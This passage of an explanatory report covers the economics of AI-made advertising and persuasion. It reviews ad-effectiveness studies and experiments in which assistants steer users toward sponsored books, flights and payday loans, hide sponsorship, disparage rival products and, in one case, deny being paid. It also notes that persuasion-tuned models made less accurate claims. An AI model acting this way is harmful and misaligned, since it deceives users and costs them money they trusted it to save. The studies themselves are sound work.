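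The ban covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" still leaves room to argue about software that arrived at a manipulative ad through testing. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law are not in themselves manipulative, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat personalised ads similarly. The ban also requires significant harm, which excludes many ordinary bad purchases. An older EU directive on unfair commercial practices does not require significant harm. It prohibits misleading and aggressive practices likely to change the average consumer's decision.

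The shoe ad shows how much these rules can miss. If the ad says nothing false, it may not be deceptive, and a company could argue that Ann could easily have ignored it. Her $20 loss is unlikely to count as significant harm under the AI Act. An American regulator might have a stronger case if it showed that the same system causes small losses to millions of people, but it would first need evidence that their purchases were mistakes.

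### How to test for a mistake

One source of evidence is what experts buy for themselves. *Do Pharmacists Buy Bayer?* (Bronnenberg, Dubé and colleagues, 2015) matched American households' purchases to a survey of their main shoppers' knowledge and occupations. In 2013, the CVS pharmacy chain's website charged $6.29 for 100 Bayer aspirin tablets and $1.99 for 100 of its own, with the same dose of the same active ingredient. The average household chose a national brand of headache remedy 26% of the time, compared with 9% for pharmacists.

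Income doesn't seem to explain the gap. The researchers compared people with similar incomes who shopped at the same chain, in the same area and quarter. Shoppers who could name the active ingredient in every remedy were 19 percentage points more likely to buy the store brand than those who could name none. Registered nurses knew far more about the ingredients than lawyers did, although lawyers have more schooling and higher pay.

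The same test suggests that most food brands don't depend on buyers' mistakes. Chefs bought store-brand salt, sugar and baking soda 77% of the time, compared with 60% for the average household. But across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2% less likely to buy a national brand, so even people who know food well will pay extra for many brands.

Bronnenberg and colleagues estimate that if everyone chose headache remedies as pharmacists and physicians do, and prices stayed the same, consumer surplus would rise by 4% of what people spend on them. The national brands' profits would fall by 19% of that spending. The estimate assumes that experts and other people would get the same benefit from a brand. If believing in Bayer makes it work better, as ads may have made Claritin work better for some people in the allergy trial, correcting the belief could leave a buyer worse off.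 The study doesn't show that ads caused the mistakes, although it found suggestive evidence that knowledge made more difference for more heavily advertised health products.

Another test is to change something that should be irrelevant and see whether people choose differently. Bertrand, Karlan and colleagues did this in *What's Advertising Content Worth?* (2010) with a South African lender that made small loans at high interest. In 2003 the lender sent letters to 53,194 former clients, randomly varying the interest rate and eight features of the letter. Cutting the rate by one percentage point a month increased the share who applied by 0.3 percentage points. A photograph of a woman had about the same effect as cutting the rate by two points, or a quarter of the average rate. Leaving out suggestions for how to use the money also had about this effect, as did showing one example loan instead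 of four.

On a typical loan of 1,000 rand (about $150) over four months, a two-point cut would save the borrower 80 rand. A photograph is no reason to give up 80 rand, so some clients' choices clearly depended on something irrelevant. It's less clear which clients were mistaken. Some may have taken a bad loan because of the photograph, while others who got no photograph may have thrown away a letter offering a loan they needed. Bertrand and colleagues found no significant link between the content of the letters and failure to repay, but only about 4,000 people took out loans, so the study could have missed one. The single example loan may also have worked by making the letter easier to read.

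The researchers had only modest success predicting which features would matter. They calculated that detecting a feature as powerful as a one-point cut would take more than 300,000 letters. A large ad platform can quickly show an ad to that many people, so its software can find and use weaknesses too small for most academic experiments to detect.

The most direct test is to tell people how an ad influenced them and let them change their minds. The shop could offer every lamp buyer a free return and tell a random half about the cost of the bulbs. Some people would return the lamp anyway, so the shop would compare the return rates of the two groups. If 10% of the uninformed buyers and 35% of the informed ones return it, about a quarter of buyers would have chosen differently if they had known the full price.

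This works best when the explanation corrects a specific misunderstanding. If the shop says only that it chose the ad because Ann seemed anxious, she may return good shoes out of irritation, or keep a bad pair because she doesn't want to admit that the ad worked. Bernheim and Rangel's point about temptation applies here too, since a later choice isn't automatically better. Researchers can reduce the problem by giving the explanation to another random group before they buy. If people who hear it beforehand turn the shoes down, and people who hear it afterwards return them, irritation at having already paid can't be the whole reason for the returns.

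None of these tests would quickly expose a glossy product, because its buyers are still happy with it. Auditors would need to track, for months or years, the ratings of products that a platform recommends and compare them with the ratings of similar products it could have recommended. If the recommended products start out with equally good ratings but their ratings fall faster, the platform may be choosing products whose faults take longer to appear.

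## How much AI-made advertising changes behaviour

Most of the ads people see don't change what they buy, and advertisers don't need them to. If it costs half a cent to show someone a lamp ad and an extra sale earns the shop $25, the ad breaks even if one in 5,000 viewers buys a lamp because of it. An effect that small is very hard to measure, because people buy lamps for many other reasons.

### The effect of ordinary ads

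*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and brokerages spent $2.8 million on ads. Most reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on the spending (the range of returns that fit the data) was over 100 percentage points wide. According to a World Bank blog post, only 3 of the 25 experiments were large enough to distinguish a campaign that broke even from one that returned 50%.

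The working paper *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013) uses a typical retail campaign to show why returns are hard to measure. The campaign cost 14 cents per person, so at a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few spent a lot. So an experiment with 200,000 people would miss a 35-cent effect about three times in four.

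Comparing people who happened to see an ad with people who didn't is cheaper than running an experiment, but more likely to mislead. The campaign's effect of 35 cents is 5% of average sales, so if the people who saw the ad would have spent 5% more anyway, the campaign would look twice as effective as it was.

eBay discovered how large this error can be in experiments that Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis published in 2015. When the company stopped paying for ads on searches that included its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through unpaid search results. It then stopped its other Google search ads in about 30% of American media markets, and sales there barely changed. Standard statistical methods had suggested a return of over 1,600%, while the experiment suggested that eBay was losing 63% of what it spent. The ads did attract new and occasional customers, but most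 of the money went on reaching frequent customers who would have come anyway.

Less famous sellers may get more from their ads. *Advertising Spillovers in Mobile Apps* (2025) reports an experiment in which paid ads for an app also increased its unpaid traffic, the opposite of what happened at eBay. Tadelis, Hooton and Manjeer, the last two of whom worked at Meta, found that spending on ads significantly increased advertisers' revenues and purchases. Returns were higher for advertisers that put more effort into learning and collected more sophisticated data.

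*TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) estimates how television ads affected American store sales of 288 brands of packaged goods. Advertisers buy most airtime in bulk and well in advance, so the number of ads that run in a city in a given week varies partly by chance. The paper uses this chance variation to separate the effect of the ads from other causes of sales.

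The median advertising elasticity was 0.014, so 10% more advertising would raise a brand's sales by only 0.14%, even counting later purchases. Two thirds of the estimates were statistically indistinguishable from zero. More than 80% of the brands would have made more money by advertising slightly less in a typical week. Dorfman and Steiner's formula implies that a brand with the median elasticity and a price elasticity of 2 should spend 0.7% of its revenue on ads.

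A newer paper by Korkames, Stanley and Stremersch (2025), *Meta-analysis of advertising effectiveness*, reached a similar estimate by combining 538 elasticities from earlier research. Such averages tend to be too high, partly because studies that find a clear positive effect are more likely to be published. After correcting for this and other biases, they put the average elasticity at 0.0008 in the short term and 0.03 in the long term. Internet ads had the highest elasticity of any medium, but even under very favourable conditions the estimates only approached 0.10.

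### Clicks and extra purchases

Because purchases are rare, advertisers and researchers often count clicks instead. Suppose the lamp shop runs two ads, showing each one to 10,000 people and withholding it from another 10,000 similar people.

| | Ad for people searching for the shop by name | Ad for people reading about home offices |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 500 | 100 |
| Purchases after a click | 100 | 5 |
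| All purchases by people shown the ad | 202 | 18 |
| All purchases by the comparison group | 200 | 10 |
| Incremental purchases | 2 | 8 |

The first ad gets five times as many clicks, but the second sells four times as many extra lamps. Counting purchases after a click is misleading for both ads, because it includes people who clicked on the first ad but were going to buy anyway, and leaves out people who saw the second ad, didn't click and came back later to buy.

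*Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2023) compared this kind of count with the results of 2,226 experiments on Meta's platforms. "Last-click" attribution, a standard industry method, credits a purchase to an ad if the buyer clicked on it within the previous week or so and has clicked on no other ad since. In the paper's 2026 version, last-click purchases per dollar explained only 19% of the variation between campaigns in the purchases per dollar that the ads caused. In 12% to 20% of cases, an advertiser who used last clicks to decide whether a campaign was worth running would make a different decision from one who used experiments.

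Ads can increase visits to a website by a larger percentage than they increase sales. In display-ad experiments analysed by Johnson and Lewis, the visitors that ads brought in were less likely to buy than the site's usual visitors, so a 10% rise in visitors led to only a 5% to 7% rise in buyers.

Meta runs experiments, called lift tests, that withhold a campaign's ads from a random group of users. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) explains that these users see the ad that came next in the auction instead. The comparison measures how many sales the campaign added for the advertiser, but not how many it added across all sellers. If a lamp shop's ad is replaced by a rival lamp shop's, the first shop's extra sales may be sales the rival lost.

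A platform's revenue is an even worse guide to what its users get. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the number of ads in search results. Showing the most ads raised advertising revenue per user by 43%, but purchases and other conversions per user fell across paid and unpaid listings combined. People also searched about 3% more, perhaps because they had more trouble finding what they wanted.

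### Ads that AI wrote or drew

The largest field test of AI-written ads measured clicks. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to suggest new versions of advertisers' text. Facebook advertisers had often tested several texts with the same picture, so the researchers used pairs of these texts to train a scoring model that predicted which would get more clicks. They then used the scoring model to rate new ads written by the language model, and trained the language model further to make highly rated wording more likely.

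For ten weeks in early 2024, an experiment randomly assigned 34,849 American advertisers to get suggestions from either this model or an older one that only imitated good ads. The new model raised click rates by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%, or two extra clicks per 1,000 views. The confidence interval for the increase is wide, from under 1% to about 13%.

Both groups had an AI tool, so the test measures the effect of training on clicks, not how AI compares with human copywriters. Advertisers with the new model also ran 18.5% more versions of their ads. Since Facebook tends to show the versions that perform best, some of the gain may have come from having more versions to choose from. Jiang and colleagues, all current or former Meta employees, used clicks as a stand-in for purchases because purchases were too rare to give a clear signal.

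AI-made pictures have produced larger gains in some tests. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) summarises experiments by Hyesoo Lee, Vilma Todri, Panagiotis Adamopoulos and Anindya Ghose. Ads that AI created from scratch got up to 19% more clicks than ads by human experts. Using AI only to edit the experts' ads brought no significant improvement. The researchers think the existing designs limited what the AI could do.

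Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura tested AI-made pictures in an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company. Their system used the results to choose which pictures to try next, and marketers checked that the pictures suited the brand. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, gives average click rates of 0.98% for these pictures, 0.78% for those from another AI system built only to make attractive pictures, and 0.65% for a professional designer's.

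That is a 50% advantage over the designer. Eighteen months later, during a busy booking season, the advantage had shrunk to 4%, with the AI pictures at 3.38% and the company's new human-made campaign at 3.24%. Both rates were more than three times as high as in the first test, so timing probably mattered far more than who made the ads.

In *Generative AI and Personalized Video Advertisements*, Kapoor and Kumar (2025) worked with an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. They randomly divided 21,328 of its customers into three groups and sent each customer one ad on WhatsApp. The first group got a video in which an AI-generated likeness of the brand's ambassador greeted each customer by name and mentioned something related to their past purchases. The second group got a picture with similarly tailored text, and everyone in the third group got the same video.

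The tailored videos raised the click rate by 9.4 percentage points compared with the tailored pictures and by 6.5 points compared with the general video. The general video therefore beat the tailored pictures by about 3 points, so part of the 9.4-point gain comes from using video rather than pictures. MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* cautions that each customer saw only one ad and that the novelty may wear off. The researchers roughly estimate that 100,000 such videos would cost $220,000 to make with AI, compared with $12 million if a celebrity recorded each one.

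Tailoring had much less effect in a smaller live test in Britain. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used three language models to write Facebook and Instagram ads for a newspaper article. They tailored versions to men, women, young adults and people over 55 by adapting the tone, the themes or the details that each ad emphasised. None of the three approaches significantly increased likes, shares and other interactions overall. Adapting the tone seemed to backfire among people over 55, as 14% interacted with those ads, compared with 19% for the general version.

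But each kind of ad reached only about 2,500 people, so the test could easily have missed a gain as small as the 6.7% in Meta's trial. It also wasn't a true randomised experiment, because Meta's software kept choosing whom to show each ad to, and that choice depended partly on the wording. With no instructions about whom to target, 63% of the people shown an ad without text were men, compared with 54% for an ad written in a tone meant for women. Ads written in a tone meant for older people reached fewer of them than the ad without text did. If two texts get different click rates, the reason may therefore be that different kinds of people saw them.

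### When people know that AI made the ad

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, asked 800 Americans to choose between a human-made and an AI-made ad for a fictional phone, and 59.1% preferred the AI-made one. The advantage was largest for ads that relied on expert authority (63.0%) or the phone's popularity (62.5%), and it disappeared for ads that claimed the offer was about to end (51.5%). Each participant had to pick one ad from a single pair, so the experiment measured which ad people liked better, not whether either ad would lead them to buy the phone.

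The participants then guessed which ad AI had made, and 58.4% got it right. Of those who guessed right, 50.3% had chosen the AI-made ad, an almost even split, compared with 71.5% of those who guessed wrong. Meguellati and colleagues argue that AI-made ads win even when people recognise them, but they compare the 50.3% with the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human-made ads, including those who guessed wrong. Participants guessed after choosing, so some may have assumed that AI had made the ad they liked less, which could explain part of the gap between the two groups.

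The evidence is clearer when people are told directly that AI made an ad. In the experiments that NYU Stern summarises, this disclosure reduced the click rate by 31.5%, and The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* reports that the figure comes from the field test. If an unlabelled AI-made ad gets 19% more clicks than a human-made one, and a label then removes 31.5% of those clicks, the labelled ad gets about 18% fewer clicks than the human-made one. The two figures may not combine this way, since 19% is the highest gain the researchers found.

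The drop in clicks doesn't show whether labels help or harm viewers. Someone who trusted a coffee ad because it looked expensive has good reason to trust it less after learning that AI made it for almost nothing. But a label can also lead someone to ignore an accurate ad for a cheaper lamp and pay more for another one.

### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A conversation with GPT-4o changed their opinions about 40% more than a 200-word message from the same model did, and over a third of the change remained a month later.

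Training models specifically to persuade made them up to 51% more persuasive. In one method, which resembled Meta's, a scoring model learned from earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds, then picked the most promising of several possible replies. Telling a model to focus on facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring the conversation to the person added an average of less than one point on the 100-point scale.

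The researchers also checked over 466,000 of the models' claims and found that methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. About 62% of GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to concentrate on facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points, and about three in ten of the claims it produced were inaccurate.

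The false claims themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to invent evidence, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. A more likely explanation for the false claims is that a model runs out of true facts when it has to produce dozens of relevant ones in a few minutes.

Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar role for facts in a study that *Nature* published the same month. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a short conversation with a model that supported Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale. That is about four times the estimated effect of video ads from the two previous elections. In Canada and Poland, similar conversations moved opposing voters by around 10 points. A model was much less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts. In all three countries,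 models that supported right-leaning candidates made more false claims than those that supported their opponents.

The evidence on tailoring is less consistent. Meguellati and colleagues cite one experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters about two-thirds of the time when it had demographic information about them, and another in which tailoring added only modestly to a good general message. In their own earlier experiment with 400 people, one-line AI-written phone ads appealed more to people high in openness when the text targeted that trait, but ads aimed at anxious people didn't appeal to them more than to others.

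These results may not carry over to shopping, because changing a purchase costs money, unlike changing an answer on a political scale, and because a $30 lamp offers fewer facts to argue about than immigration does. The next section covers experiments in which assistants sell products, which are closer to advertising. If information does persuade people to buy, it would benefit them only when it is true, and training a model for sales can also make it more deceptive.

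### When people can look away

Participants in most of these experiments had agreed, usually for pay, to read a message or talk to a chatbot that they could have ignored outside a study. Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and colleagues took this into account in a 2025 study with 10,417 participants. Once people had seen the material, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign ads. The researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary campaigning, including the cost of getting voters' attention. But they judged ordinary campaigning much easier to expand, because few voters choose to talk to a political chatbot.

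The same applies to a sponsored chatbot that opens when someone clicks an ad. Suppose it persuades 10 in 100 of the people who talk to it to buy a lamp. If only 2 in 100 people who see the ad start a conversation, the chatbot sells two lamps per 1,000 viewers. If some of those buyers had already decided to buy a lamp, the chatbot caused even fewer sales. The effects of general assistants such as ChatGPT may shrink less outside the laboratory, because people come to them with questions about what to buy.

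### From changed behaviour to a benefit

Even a perfect measure of extra purchases would not show whether the buyers benefited. The eight extra lamp buyers in the second column of the table may have learned about a lamp that suits them, or they may all have missed the small print about the bulbs.

Small effects on behaviour also don't guarantee small effects on the audience. Suppose 1,000 people buy lamps at $30 and a campaign adds ten buyers, a rise of 1%. If all ten miss the small print and lose $15 each, as Ann did, they lose $150 in total. But if the campaign also builds enough loyalty for the shop to raise its price by 50 cents, the other 1,000 buyers lose $500. If it instead brings in new competition that pushes the price down by 50 cents, they gain $500. An experiment that shows the ad to some people and withholds it from others can't detect either change, because both groups pay the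 same price.

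## Assistants that recommend sponsored products

Someone who asks an assistant which lamp to buy wants to hear the answer, so a sales pitch inside it already has their attention. If the company behind the assistant earns more from one lamp than from another, it can steer the user toward the more profitable one by leaving out other lamps, listing it first or describing it more warmly.

### When the adviser is also the seller

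On a search page, ads appear in separate boxes, and people can skip them or remove them with an ad blocker. In a conversation, an assistant can promote a product in the same sentence that answers the user's question. An ad blocker can't easily remove the sponsored part, and the user may not know it's there.

People may also expect impartial help from an assistant, which they wouldn't expect from a salesperson. Suppose Ann asks an assistant to pick the best of five lamps for her room. If it always picks the best one, she can buy it without looking further. But suppose that half the time it names a sponsor's lamp instead, and each of the five is equally likely to be the sponsor's. Then the recommended lamp is the best one only 60% of the time. If Ann knows this, she can look at the other lamps herself, but if she thinks the assistant is impartial, she has no reason to.

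Adblock Plus (2026) reports that almost a quarter of internet users call AI their main source for product research, though the company has an interest in the subject because it sells protection from ads.

### An experiment with a bookshop

The best evidence on steering comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks and asked each to choose a free book, to receive after the study, from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, counted as sponsored.

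The researchers built five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search engine that put the sponsored books at the top of each page. In the other four, participants talked to an assistant that displayed the sponsored books first. In one of these four, the assistant described every book neutrally, and in the other three it had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored ones. One of those three added a warning and "Sponsored" labels, and in another the assistant also had instructions to hide what it was doing. The assistant ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Alibaba's Qwen3 235b or DeepSeek v3.2.

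| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after the truth came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Assistant, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Assistant told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| The same, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| The same, told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

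People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. People using search did not pick one significantly more often, and replacing search with a neutral assistant made no significant difference. Chat by itself therefore seems to give a sponsor little advantage over search. Instructing the assistant to persuade had a large effect, which was similar for all five models.

Participants who noticed bias named the books they thought the assistant was promoting, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero, and the detection score is the average across all participants. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuading assistant reported any bias, but those who did usually named books that were sponsored.

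In the transcripts, the models praised sponsored books more, wrote an average of 67 more words about each, and more often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. They also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly. Outright false praise was rare, though it appeared 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the model gave the other books more caveats and flat descriptions. But the models chose these tactics themselves, so the pattern doesn't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

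### Did the readers lose anything?

Salvi and colleagues offered everyone $1 in place of the book to find out whether readers valued what they had chosen. The share who kept the book ranged from 30.3% to 38.7% across groups, and none of the differences between groups was significant. The researchers concluded that the assistant had produced real conviction, because people who had merely gone along with it would have taken the money.

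The test is too coarse to establish that. Suppose a reader would have valued her own pick at $1.80 and values the sponsored book at $1.20. She would keep either book rather than take $1, so the test misses her loss of 60 cents. With about 400 people in each group, it could also miss a difference of five percentage points in the share who keep their book. But the losses were probably small. In a pilot, nearly everyone took $2 over the book, so few readers can have lost more than $2 by choosing a different book.

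The offer also came after the sales talk, so it measured the book's value by the reader's new tastes. Someone who holds the persuasive view would want to know the reader's old tastes, but the experiment has no ranking of the books from before the conversation.

There is little sign that the assistant's praise made a book more enjoyable, which the complementary view says is possible. People who used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than those who searched, but they were no more confident that the book suited them and no more likely to expect to read it. The researchers could not check whether people enjoyed the books, because they could not deliver the eBooks and paid people the retail price instead.

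The informative view offers the weakest defence. The assistant may have told readers something true and useful about a sponsored book, but it promoted whichever book the software had picked at random. Had the software picked a rival, the assistant would have praised that one and attached the caveats to this one. Its recommendation was therefore no evidence that the book was the best match for the reader.

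Random sponsorship also makes the main result convincing, because the sponsored books were no better than the others on average, so the promotion must explain why people chose them. People were no more likely to keep their books, so the sponsors seem to have gained at the expense of other titles, which is business stealing.

But real sponsors aren't chosen at random. If publishers bid most for the readers who will like their books, as Nelson's argument about advertising suggests, steering could produce better matches than it did in the experiment. If the highest bidders are instead the publishers with the highest profit margins, buyers could get worse matches and pay more for them. The experiment can't show which is more common. It also can't show whether an assistant could get people to overpay, because nobody paid for a book.

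Finally, to test for mistakes, the researchers told participants what the study was about and which books were sponsored, then offered the $1 again. The share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuading version. Since roughly a third had kept the book at first, about one in seven of them changed their mind.

It is hard to say how many of these people had made a mistake. The share also fell by 3.2 points among people whose assistant had described every book neutrally, so some participants may have been reacting to the news that an AI system had promoted products to them. But the test could also miss mistakes, because participants could swap the book only for a dollar. Someone who wished she had chosen another book would have kept this one if she still thought it was worth more than $1. Letting people choose again from the list would be a better test.

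### Why labels do so little

In the bookshop, 55.5% of participants who saw the warning and labels chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% of those who didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. The labels may still have had an effect, because the margins of error Salvi and colleagues report allow for anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The people who saw labels took part about three weeks later than those who didn't, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But even a 12-point fall would have left almost half of the participants choosing a sponsored book.

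The researchers suspect that people saw the labels but didn't connect them to the assistant's arguments. The tactics in the transcripts suggest that the labels also disclose too little. Readers who see a label beside the sponsored book learn that someone paid to promote it, but not that the lukewarm description of the next book is part of the same promotion.

People can also miss the label. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that placed products in its answers based on the conversation and a profile of the user. They had 179 people use it for tasks such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter. Some got no ads, some got ads without a label, and some got ads with a "Sponsored" link in the corner of the response. About half of the people with the link didn't notice it, and only a handful clicked it.

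Between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups with ads noticed products or brands, but many didn't recognise them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn in the answers and assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Some mistook the advertisers' links for references. Participants using GPT-4o rated the chatbot as more credible and helpful when it inserted unlabelled ads than when it had no ads.

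Participants' opinion changed when they were asked about advertising. They called the practice manipulative and intrusive, and several felt tricked. One complained that a cover letter written for a job application advertised Canva, a design tool. About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads or told it to stop, many more than used the link. Tang and colleagues therefore suggest letting users control ads by talking to the chatbot. This would help only if the chatbot answered truthfully, but one participant said it had denied being paid to advertise.

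Each group in this study had only about 30 people, and both models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, are now old. The chatbot added a product whenever one was even remotely relevant to the response, which probably made the ads easier to notice than occasional ads would be.

### Flights at twice the price

The bookshop models had explicit orders to persuade. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when a company only encourages them to favour its sponsors. They listed seven situations in which the interests of the user and the company conflict:

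- choosing between a cheap product and an expensive sponsored one
- handling a request to buy from a company that isn't a sponsor
- describing a sponsored product and its rival honestly
- telling the user about the sponsorship
- mentioning a sponsored product's flaws
- solving a problem that a sponsor would charge to solve
- deciding whether to promote a harmful service

In most of the tests, the model acted as a travel-booking assistant. Its system prompt, which the user doesn't see, contained an instruction to give priority to certain airlines. The user was simulated, so the tests measure what models recommend, not what people buy. In the main test, the model had to choose between two flights with similar schedules. The sponsored one cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700, according to a later replication. A traveller who took the sponsored flight would pay about $750 more on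 average.

Of the 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Harm is easier to identify here than in the bookshop, because the test gives no reason to prefer the more expensive sponsored flight. Most of what the traveller loses goes to the airline and the booking company, so total surplus may hardly change.

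On average, models recommended the sponsored flight 64.1% of the time to users who seemed better off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poorer. The researchers hinted at income through the user's job and circumstances. These averages are safer to rely on than the results for single models, which the paper sometimes reports inconsistently. It gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate for poorer users as 27% in one place and 0% in another.

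To separate the user's interest from the company's, Wu and colleagues gave the models exact figures for wealth and commission and fitted this equation to their choices:

P = σ(α − β(cₛ − cₙ)/w + γrcₛ)

P is the probability that a model recommends the sponsored flight, cₛ is the price of that flight, cₙ is the price of the cheaper one, w is the user's wealth and r is the company's commission as a share of the price. A high α makes the model more likely to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the prices, the user's wealth or the commission. A high β gives more weight to the cost to the user relative to their wealth, and a high γ gives more weight to the commission. The function σ converts the total into a probability.

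Most models responded to the user's wealth, but less consistently to the commission. In the replication, raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed GPT-3.5's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. A salesperson on commission would respond to the commission, but the models seem to have favoured the sponsored option by default and recommended it less often when the user looked unable to afford it. Even so, when users could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the expensive one 21% of the time on average.

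Most models recommended fewer sponsored flights when the company instructed them to serve only the customer. But GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended more of them in nearly every case, often at rates above 90%. A company that writes such an instruction therefore has to test how its model responds.

### Hidden sponsorship and harmful loans

In another test, the simulated user asked to book a flight with a particular airline that wasn't a sponsor. Every model brought up a sponsored alternative at least some of the time. GPT-5.1 did so 88% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast always did. On the informative view, hearing of another flight could help a traveller, but the sponsored flight was again much more expensive. When models mentioned it, on average they didn't disclose that it was sponsored 65% of the time, and they left out the price 21% of the time.

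Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the flights themselves. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never described the sponsored flight more favourably than the one the user had asked for, but it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time. These answers would have passed a check for false claims, and Claude's would also have passed a check for biased wording.

The most worrying results concern payday loans, which are short-term, very high-cost loans. A simulated user in financial trouble asked for advice, and the model's system prompt included an instruction to promote payday lenders when this was necessary for the user's benefit. Nine of the ten models tested promoted the lenders more than 60% of the time, and some always did. Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them 0% to 1% of the time. The possibility that a costly loan is occasionally someone's best option can hardly explain rates as high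 as those of the other nine.

When a student asked for help with a maths problem, by contrast, every model solved it, but many then recommended a sponsored study service that the student no longer needed. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 Mini and Llama 4 Maverick never recommended the service.

The newest models in these tests date from late 2025, and their makers have since released several more. Tests of newer models are less complete. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Two of the ten are newer than the models in the original study. Qwen3.5-9B (February 2026) recommended the sponsored flight 81% of the time, and Qwen3.6-35B (April 2026) 73% of the time.

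A more recent study by Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University tested how a user's wealth affects recommendations from 13 models, using 325,000 trials. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights to wealthy users that cost an average of $198 more than those it recommended to poor users, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Wealthier travellers may prefer more comfortable flights, but that doesn't justify recommending a more expensive flight when they have asked for the cheapest one. The result suggests that newer models still treat richer and poorer users differently, but the study didn't test sponsorship.

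### Asking for a table

Maier and colleagues also tested a way for users to counter steering. They added a short request to the user's message, asking the assistant to list every flight in a neutral comparison table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. The rate of sponsored recommendations fell from 46.9% to 1.0% on the ten open-weight models and from 53.0% to zero on the two OpenAI models. With GPT-4o, the request worked much better than a company instruction to serve only the customer, which reduced the rate from 45% to 26%.

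The table may not account for most of the reduction, because the request also told the model to choose by price. A version without the table, which asked only for the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule, reduced the rate on the open-weight models to 2.4%, nearly as low as with the table. Asking the assistant to act as an independent travel adviser worked less well, leaving the rate at 20.1%. Giving the model a definite rule that leaves no room to favour a sponsor seems to help most.

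This is easy with two similar flights, because the cheaper one is better. A reader who wants a good novel can't give the assistant such a simple rule. The request also works only if the assistant knows about the cheap flight and includes it in the table. If only well-informed users know to make the request, everyone else remains exposed, like the hotel guests in Gabaix and Laibson's model who don't think about the extras.

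Asking for a table doesn't help someone considering a payday loan. In the replication, the two OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in all 200 trials, and the open-weight models did so in 958 of 1,000. The researchers counted any mention of the lenders, including warnings against them, but a check of 30 replies suggested that this inflated the figures by less than 2%. Although they tested the table request only on flights, they argue that someone in financial distress isn't in a position to shop around. A table would at best identify the cheapest payday loan, and the person may instead need advice on how to avoid borrowing. Maier and colleagues conclude that the only protection left is to train models to refuse such promotions.

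The replication also shows that the exact percentages depend heavily on how the answers are classified. In both studies, another language model read and classified many of the answers. When Maier and colleagues had three different models classify the same answers about flights, the sponsored rate came out as 47%, 65% or 71%. In an early attempt, the classifying model ran out of space before it could reply, and the rate appeared to be 4.7%. The table request reduced the rate to below 2% whichever model did the classifying.

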